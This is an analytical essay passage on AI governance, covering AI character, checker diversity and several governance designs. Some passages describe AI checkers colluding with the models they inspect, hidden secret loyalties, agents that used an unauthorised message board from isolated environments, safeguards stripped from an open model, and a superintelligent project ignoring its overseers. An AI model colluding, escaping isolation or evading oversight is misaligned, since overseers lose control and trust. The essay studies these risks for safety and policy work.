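Developers can influence values more directly, by deciding how their models behave. In 80,000 Hours' *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), MacAskill argues that as AI takes over more of the economy, its character will become "the personality of most of the world's workforce". AI systems would advise heads of state, run armies, and help ordinary people with moral dilemmas. A handful of companies, and perhaps only a few people within them, currently decide that character.

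Human advisers are biased too, but in different directions. If a million teachers each push their pupils slightly towards their own politics, much of the effect cancels out, whereas one model that gives the same slight push to 500 million users moves them all in the same direction. If it changed the minds of 1% of them, that would be five million people. MacAskill expects the effect to grow because people without strong views are happy to be guided, and will trust their AI advisers more over time. He adds that the character of today's models may set a precedent for superintelligence.

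A model that always did as its user asked would spread its makers' views less, but it would also help people do harm. MacAskill would give AI broad concerns that most people share, such as how an action affects others, without having it promote a particular moral theory. The AI could also help users reflect on their own values. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, points out that many people find it creepy for an AI to try to improve them, and would object more strongly if its designers had very different values from theirs.

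People who object to one model's character can switch to another, but companies competing for the same customers may all give their models the same inoffensive manner. People who never notice a model's influence also have no reason to switch.

### The kind of diversity that checking needs

The benefit of using several AI systems as checkers depends on how often they all miss the same fault. The number of models or companies doesn't measure this, but a developer could estimate it by planting known faults. If three checkers each miss 100 of 1,000 planted faults, and their misses are independent, about one fault should get past all three. If 50 do, the second and third checkers add much less than independent checkers would. The test covers only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant, so it would probably miss a new form of deception.

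Adding a mediocre checker of a different kind can help more than adding another good one of the same kind. If three checkers together miss 5% of faults because they share one outcome half the time, a fourth just like them would leave the figure at 5%. A checker that independently missed 30% of faults would cut it to 1.5%. The independent checker could be a person, or a simple program that logs every website an agent contacts and stores the log where the agent cannot alter it.

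Using more checkers also produces more false alarms. If each of three independent checkers wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions, about 14% of harmless actions will trigger at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95³). Somebody has to investigate those alarms, and a company in a hurry may start to ignore them.

The checkers also need a reason to report what they find and no easy way to collude with the system they are checking. Rival companies have such a reason, but their AI systems may not share it, so one company's model could still collude with the rival model it was meant to inspect.

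AI systems can check one another's work well without having diverse values, and the reverse is also possible. If five companies each hired similar people to write similar rules for their models, the models could make different programming mistakes, and so catch one another's errors, yet give nearly the same advice about morality and religion. Keeping values varied requires different people to decide what the models are like, and users who keep learning from one another as well as from AI.

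## Governance designs and what each gives up

Ideal AI governance would stop anyone from locking in their values, keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them, ensure that somebody could correct a faulty system, and keep working even if a powerful person tried to break it. Most proposals limit misuse and allow correction by giving some organisation a great deal of control, and then have to restrain that organisation. Under proposals that leave control spread out, nobody can enforce a rule on everyone else.

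### An international project

MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) sets out an unusually concrete plan for a single project. A group of mostly democratic governments would pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build AGI and eventually superintelligence, and would ban the largest training runs outside the project. MacAskill calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network.

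The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries important to chip-making: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group so that China is more likely to join later. He admits that such a small group is unjust to most of the world's people, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to give other countries a real say.

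| Who holds shares | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founding members together | 15% |
| All countries that keep to the rules | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% |

Countries would vote in proportion to their shares. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need the support of two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members (six of nine). These include which company builds the AI, what rules it must follow, when to deploy it and whether to publish its weights. The United States would have to persuade five other founders, and any four founders could block a major decision.

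The requirement for six founders may be the only real limit on American power. Companies could own shares but not vote. If their shares and any unsold shares were not counted, the United States could have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to reach two-thirds without help.

MacAskill also wants physical safeguards in case the American government tries to seize the AI. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require the agreement of six founders. The switches would also let any founder disrupt the project. If each of the nine had a 1% chance per year of using its switch by mistake or for blackmail, the chance of a needless shutdown would be about 9% per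 year (1 − 0.99⁹).

The project would limit misuse and correct faults well, provided it hosted its models instead of releasing them. Members would need its permission for any other training run of more than 10²⁷ operations, and would have to let inspectors check that the resulting AI could not do much of the work of AI research. Non-member countries that followed the rules would get cheap access to the project's AI, a share of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

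China might still refuse. MacAskill would therefore have the project use perhaps three or ten times as much computing power as companies otherwise would, so that it could slow down at dangerous moments without losing its lead. Scher and colleagues cite a rate of algorithmic improvement at which a rival would need about one year to make up a threefold difference in computing power and about two years to make up a tenfold one. MacAskill accepts that the larger training runs would also bring AGI sooner.

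MacAskill tentatively considers this the best feasible option, but he worries that bureaucracy could cause bad decisions and that the project would concentrate more power than well-regulated private development. A UN-led project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but Security Council members could deadlock it, and authoritarian governments would demand concessions.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) presents Intelsat as proof that countries can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic importance. Intelsat is weaker evidence that a dominant member would keep cooperating. An international telephone network has little use without partners in other countries, so the United States had a lasting reason to keep them. A country with superintelligent AI might no longer need partners.

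MacAskill thinks the allies could persuade the United States to join by sharing the cost and guaranteeing it chips, or by threatening to withhold chip-making equipment. He argues that the threats need not be very credible because the United States would give up so little. Such a small concession makes the plan more feasible but limits how much protection the other members get.

### An allied partnership built in stages

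Belfield would have the United States and its allies build up to a joint project in stages. They would start with a pilot, invest more if it went well, bring in the remaining projects, and only then seek agreements with adversaries.

Other institutions would support the partnership. Companies would first have to notify their governments of large training runs, and might later need approval. An international agency would check each country's regulation, and countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. Auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with a secret training run. If a company had diverted 1% of its chips, 300 random challenges would have a 95% chance of reaching at least one diverted chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

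Building in stages lets governments discover that an institution is badly designed before they depend on it. Inspectors and chip controls would be useful even if the partners never merged their projects. But Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to build, and in 2026 the leading companies were already discussing AI that improves itself. The last stages would also remove the rival companies that might have exposed the partnership's mistakes.

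### One trainer and many sellers

A single project might be safer if it did very little. Davidson and Hadshar suggested that it could do only the initial training (*pre-training*) and the tests for catastrophic risks. More than five private companies would then fine-tune the model, build products with it, test them for particular uses and compete to sell them.

The law would forbid the project to do anything beyond its narrow task, so it could not charge customers monopoly prices or use its profits and its AI to influence politicians. Western companies would stop racing to train ever-larger models, since only the project could train them. Customers could still choose between companies that had given the same model different characters.

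The danger would come from inside the project, which would still need to build AI agents that could carry out AI research, the ability most likely to turn a short lead into a long one. The companies would see only the finished models, and only the project's staff could use the agents. Close monitoring might reveal a forbidden use, but Davidson and Hadshar leave open whether anyone could reliably limit the project's power this way.

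The companies would also need a way to modify the model. If six companies each held a copy of the weights, and each had a 5% chance of having it stolen in a given year, there would be a 26% chance of at least one theft (1 − 0.95⁶). They could instead fine-tune the model on the project's computers. That would be more secure, and the project could replace a faulty model for everyone, but the project could also cut off any company it disliked. In both cases, all the companies would inherit any fault from pre-training.

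### Safeguards against a takeover

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards for whoever leads in AI, whether a company or a government. Developers would enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share their best AI with several other parties. Governments would set principles for their own use of AI, oversee developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

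In *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill proposes requiring AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. Security measures would limit even senior executives' access, and more than one branch of government would oversee the developers, so that a president could not simply tell a loyal agency to ignore misconduct.

Rules like these would be most useful against an openly illegal order. A robot that obeyed the law would refuse to surround a parliament, but it might obey an elected leader who had first changed the law or replaced the judges. Checks for secret loyalties address covert plots, though auditors have to find behaviour that a skilled developer hid. Sharing the best AI makes it harder for a few people to gain exclusive access. The developer could give the legislature, the courts and rival companies hosted access without publishing the weights.

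Buying from several suppliers makes it less likely that one person secretly controls everything. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of having built a secret loyalty into its robots:

| Share of the army with a secret loyalty | One supplier | Three equal, independent suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Any of it | 10% | 27% |
| At least two-thirds | 10% | 2.8% |
| All of it | 10% | 0.1% |

Splitting the robot army among three suppliers makes plotters much less likely to control all of it, but more likely to control some of it. The split therefore helps most if a third of the robots could not defeat the rest. It would not help if all three suppliers had adapted the same compromised model.

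These safeguards can make an AI harder to correct. If an AI refuses orders from its developer's chief executive, even an honest one may be unable to fix it. The developer could require several people, including some from outside the company, to approve any change to the AI's rules. That would slow repairs but make it much harder for one person to build in a secret loyalty.

The main weakness is that the people who would have to adopt these safeguards are often the people they are meant to restrain. A president has little reason to welcome robots that might refuse an order, and a company with a long lead has little reason to share its AI. Both may be more willing before they know who will be ahead, since the rules would protect them if someone else took the lead.

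### Commitments that expire

MacAskill wants important new laws and institutions for AI to end automatically unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison that every constitution should expire after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". Governments could measure a law's term by how much computing AI had done, so that the law expired sooner if the world was changing faster. If a law allowed the equivalent of 20 years of computing at today's rate, and the yearly amount tripled each year, it would expire in the fourth year, when the total would rise from 13 to 40.

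Intelsat began with interim agreements. After five years its members started negotiating permanent ones, which came into force four years later. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States in Intelsat. His proposed AGI treaty would also be temporary, and members would have to replace it within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

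An expiry date is useful when people would otherwise leave a bad rule in place out of habit. It offers much less protection against a ruler with a loyal AI army, who could ignore the date or control the vote on renewal. Even a law-abiding country might prefer to let the treaty governing a shared AGI project expire. If the members could not agree on a new treaty, the United States might be left with half the data centres and no duty to consult anyone, which would give it a reason to stall negotiations. The treaty could discourage this by requiring the project to stop training until members agreed on new terms.

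If all the rules were temporary, protections would expire too. A ban on dangerous training runs would have to win support again, perhaps after companies had grown richer and better at lobbying. Temporary rules make most sense for questions that people know too little to decide well, such as what rights AI systems should have or who should own resources in space, which are two of MacAskill's examples.

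### Access by tiers

If many developers remain, governments could let everyone use weaker AI and restrict the strongest. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose three tiers:

| Tier | Main purpose | Who could use it | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learning | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
| 2 | Research and development | Users who accept controls that tighten as the AI becomes more capable | Open or restricted |
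| 3 | The most capable and consequential work | Vetted organisations, which would have to keep full records | Not available to download |

Evaluators would rate each system on its abilities, its autonomy, its field, and its intended use and safety. Its highest rating would determine its tier. A small model for designing viruses could therefore be in tier 3 even if it was poor at everything else. So could an educational assistant that worked for long periods without supervision. Toh and Jain would have independent bodies assign the tiers so that developers don't judge their own products. They also want a limit on capability above which nobody should build AI.

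This plan would keep the benefits of open weights for smaller models, and providers could still fix or withdraw the strongest ones. Toh and Jain give little weight to safety tests on a model that anyone can later modify. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards from an open-weight model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for less than $200.

Toh and Jain acknowledge that tiers would concentrate the best AI in fewer hands, and that some developers would publish their models anyway. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, even though its hacking ability roughly matches Claude Mythos 5's and would probably put it in tier 3. If only Western governments had adopted the tiers, Western defenders might have had to apply for access to a comparable model while criminals used Kimi freely. The tiers would limit misuse well only if regulators in China and the West agreed on them.

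Whoever vets organisations for the top tier would also have considerable power. A government could let its allies in and leave out a newspaper or a human rights group. An independent body with published criteria would make this harder, but it would still need protection from the government that appointed its members.

### Controlled markets for AI agents

Tiers apply to one system at a time, so they could miss a failure that arises when many harmless agents interact. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents trade with one another in markets partly separate from the human economy. It warns of an event like the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs are thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices.

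The agents could use their own currency, and people could supervise its exchange for ordinary money. Digital credentials would show which agents were trustworthy. The agents' market could never be completely separate from the ordinary economy, because a market with no effect on the outside world would be useless. The separation would also depend on cooperation, since no single company can keep everyone else's agents out of the ordinary economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to end up trading freely in the human economy unless somebody designs an alternative.

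A controlled market would give people a new way to deal with a faulty open-weight model. Nobody can delete the copies, but the market's operator could bar agents that run on the model from buying or selling. An agent that could not pay for computers or services would probably do less damage. It might still find a way around the rules, as OpenAI's agents did when they used an unauthorised message board from supposedly isolated environments.

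The markets would do little by themselves to prevent lock-in. People with more capable agents tend to get better deals, and if agents negotiated constantly, a small advantage could grow into a large difference in wealth. A market's operator could also exclude a competitor's agents by calling them unsafe. Several markets would limit that power, but an agent banned from one could move to another unless the operators shared their lists of banned agents.

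### A federal division of powers

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose a design based on constitutional ideas about federalism and the separation of powers, in which many centres of authority would check one another. They treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses. Their reason is that AI now affects society much as institutions do, and they don't claim that it is conscious or a legal person. They examine who has economic and physical power, formal authority, and influence over knowledge and public debate.

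The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War shows that a business can already restrain a state, and that the state can push back. It is less clear that AI can be a separate check on either, since a model that one company trains and runs may have no independence from that company. Counting AI as a fourth power could make society look more balanced than it is.

How well a division of powers works depends on how many authorities must agree before they can act. Suppose five independent authorities can each recognise a dangerous AI system 80% of the time, and each wrongly objects to a harmless one 5% of the time:

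| Who can stop a system | Dangerous system stopped | Harmless system stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one authority | 99.97% | 23% |
| Any three of the five | 94% | 0.1% |
| All five together | 33% | Almost never |

Letting any one of the five authorities stop an AI system alone is the safest rule and the most disruptive. A majority rule looks like a good compromise only if the authorities are independent. If one president appoints the heads of all five, the chance of stopping a system the president favours may be close to zero under every rule. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say that their design relies on the institutions of a liberal democracy, so it offers little to people who live without them.

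### The White House commitment

The agreement that President Trump and AI executives signed on 29 September 2026 is much weaker than any of these designs. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) lists six signatory companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Görgen reports that the document encourages them to control their models during training, assign a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and hire an outside auditor. The auditor would report to an independent committee, but Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said this committee is each company's own board.

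Connor Martin used to negotiate binding national security agreements with companies for the US Treasury. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he judges the pact by the legal standard for those agreements, which must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The pact's wording is that "we believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, which nobody can enforce. The companies' only firm promises are to meet regularly and set standards. Martin adds that the pact does nothing to make work on safety as profitable as building more capable models.

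A company could therefore block its own release, but nobody else could use the commitment to block it. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the commitment more favourably, as a step towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves questions unanswered. The White House has since given the companies until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. An auditor that a company chooses and pays may still hesitate to upset it, especially if the report goes only to its board.

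OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are also planning their own standards authority, which would decide how companies should report incidents. Such cooperation could help them slow down together. Dario Amodei has asked the government to waive competition law so that companies can work together on safety. But cooperation could also make companies less willing to expose one another's faults, and the expectation that they will do so is a large part of the case for having several companies.

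### The proposals in Congress

More than a dozen advocacy groups rejected self-regulation in a letter to the Senate (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They want the government to set binding standards, require independent audits and leave states free to pass stronger laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that already cover transparency, safety plans and incident reporting.

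By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which was law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced AI, and give the government power to block dangerous models. They differ in how much they would demand of companies:

| Proposal | Distinctive powers |
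|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Places government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for harm to outsiders from their models' unintended actions, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

If a regulator is short of staff, a model that needs its approval has to wait, while a model that can be sold unless the regulator objects goes on sale. Requiring approval, as the MONITOR Act does, therefore gives better protection when the regulator is slow or overworked. It also gives more power to a regulator that wants to punish a company, because the regulator can do so by delaying approval.

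Stopping releases would not prevent every danger. Some of the worst known incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, involved agents that OpenAI was still testing. A company could also keep its best AI for itself and never ask to release it, though the evaluators in the SAFE AI Act could see such a model early. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presented the plan in November as bipartisan, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. An American regulator would also have little control over open-weight models from abroad.

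The new regulator would belong to a department whose head the president can dismiss. Courts could normally review its decisions and Congress could investigate it, but both are slow. In June 2026, a government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models for everyone. The government lifted the order 18 days later, and a lawsuit could easily have taken longer. When the leading companies are only weeks apart, a president could change who is ahead by approving one company's model promptly and delaying another's. The president could also pressure a company that refused to let the armed forces use its AI for surveillance.

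All three proposals would let stronger state laws stand, which would provide another check because a president cannot dismiss a governor. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that an earlier Senate draft would have overridden state laws on AI. Under that draft, a state might have had no power to act if a federal regulator ignored a dangerous model.

Hashim and colleagues say that requiring approval would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A formal law could even restrain the government more than the present arrangement, because a judge can more easily check a decision against written criteria than against an informal understanding between officials and a company.

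The companies are trying to influence the result. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

### The designs compared

| Design | Limits lock-in? | Limits misuse? | Keeps faults correctable? | Survives someone powerful? |
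|---|---|---|---|---|
| International project | Partly, since allies can block major decisions | Well, if China cooperates | Well, while the project hosts its AI | Only while America needs its allies |
| Allied partnership in stages | Partly, and partners can learn from a pilot | Well, while chips are scarce | Well, if the AI stays hosted | Only while allies control vital supplies |
| One trainer, many sellers | Partly, but not inside the project | Less well if many companies hold the weights | Well, if companies work on the project's computers | Poorly, since it relies on a legal ban |
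| Safeguards against a takeover | Well against secret plots | Against misuse by leaders | More slowly, if outsiders must approve changes | Only if leaders adopt them early |
| Commitments that expire | Well against habit, poorly against force | No, and bans may lapse | They help correct institutions, not models | Poorly |
| Access tiers | Poorly, since they concentrate the best AI | Well, if countries cooperate | Well for the strongest models | Only if the vetting body is independent |
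| Markets for agents | Hardly | Partly, by excluding bad agents | Partly, by containing failures | Only if operators stay independent |
| Federal division of powers | Well, if the powers are truly separate | It depends on the rules they adopt | Quickly only if one authority can act alone | Better than one regulator |
| White House commitment | No | Only if companies choose to | Only if companies choose to | No |
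| Bills in Congress | Slightly, through oversight and state laws | Partly, for American models | Before release, and afterwards for hosted models | Weakly against a president |

The last column is the least encouraging, because most of the designs that would limit misuse well rely on a central authority and would fail if somebody captured it. The federal design is harder to capture, but it may be slow to act even when everyone agrees that a system is dangerous.

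### When a project can ignore its overseers

Votes, laws and treaties work only while somebody can enforce them. MacAskill himself points out that a project with superintelligence might decide whether to give any power back. If its AI soon did more than 99% of the world's work, other countries would have little they could withhold to put pressure on it. A board member who opposed the project's plans could be outvoted, and even if the board voted against the plans, the project could ignore the vote.

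Physical controls on AI hardware might last longer than promises. Factories for advanced chips take years to build, so countries that make chips or the machines for producing them would have real bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. MacAskill suggests that allies increase this power by building more of the most advanced factories and data centres. But if these countries refused to sell new chips, a project could keep using the ones it already had. Kill switches could turn those chips off, but that would not stop the AI if the project had already copied it to a data centre without kill switches.

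Another design puts the check in the AI itself. In his draft treaty, MacAskill suggests that members forbid the project to build AI loyal to any one country or person. If this worked, the project's leaders could not use the AI to disobey the treaty, however powerful it became. But members would have to verify the AI's loyalties, which nobody can yet do reliably. They would also have to decide who could change those loyalties later. If nobody could, the members would have locked in their own values, including any mistakes.

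Overseers therefore have most influence before a project succeeds. The Forethought series includes a proposal that the United States pause its most advanced AI development for a month once AI reaches agreed levels of ability, and invite other countries to draft treaties. It is unclear how anyone would enforce the treaties. A month is also very little time, since Intelsat's members needed four years to agree on permanent terms and bring them into force. But if the countries waited until one of them had superintelligence, the rest might have nothing to bargain with.
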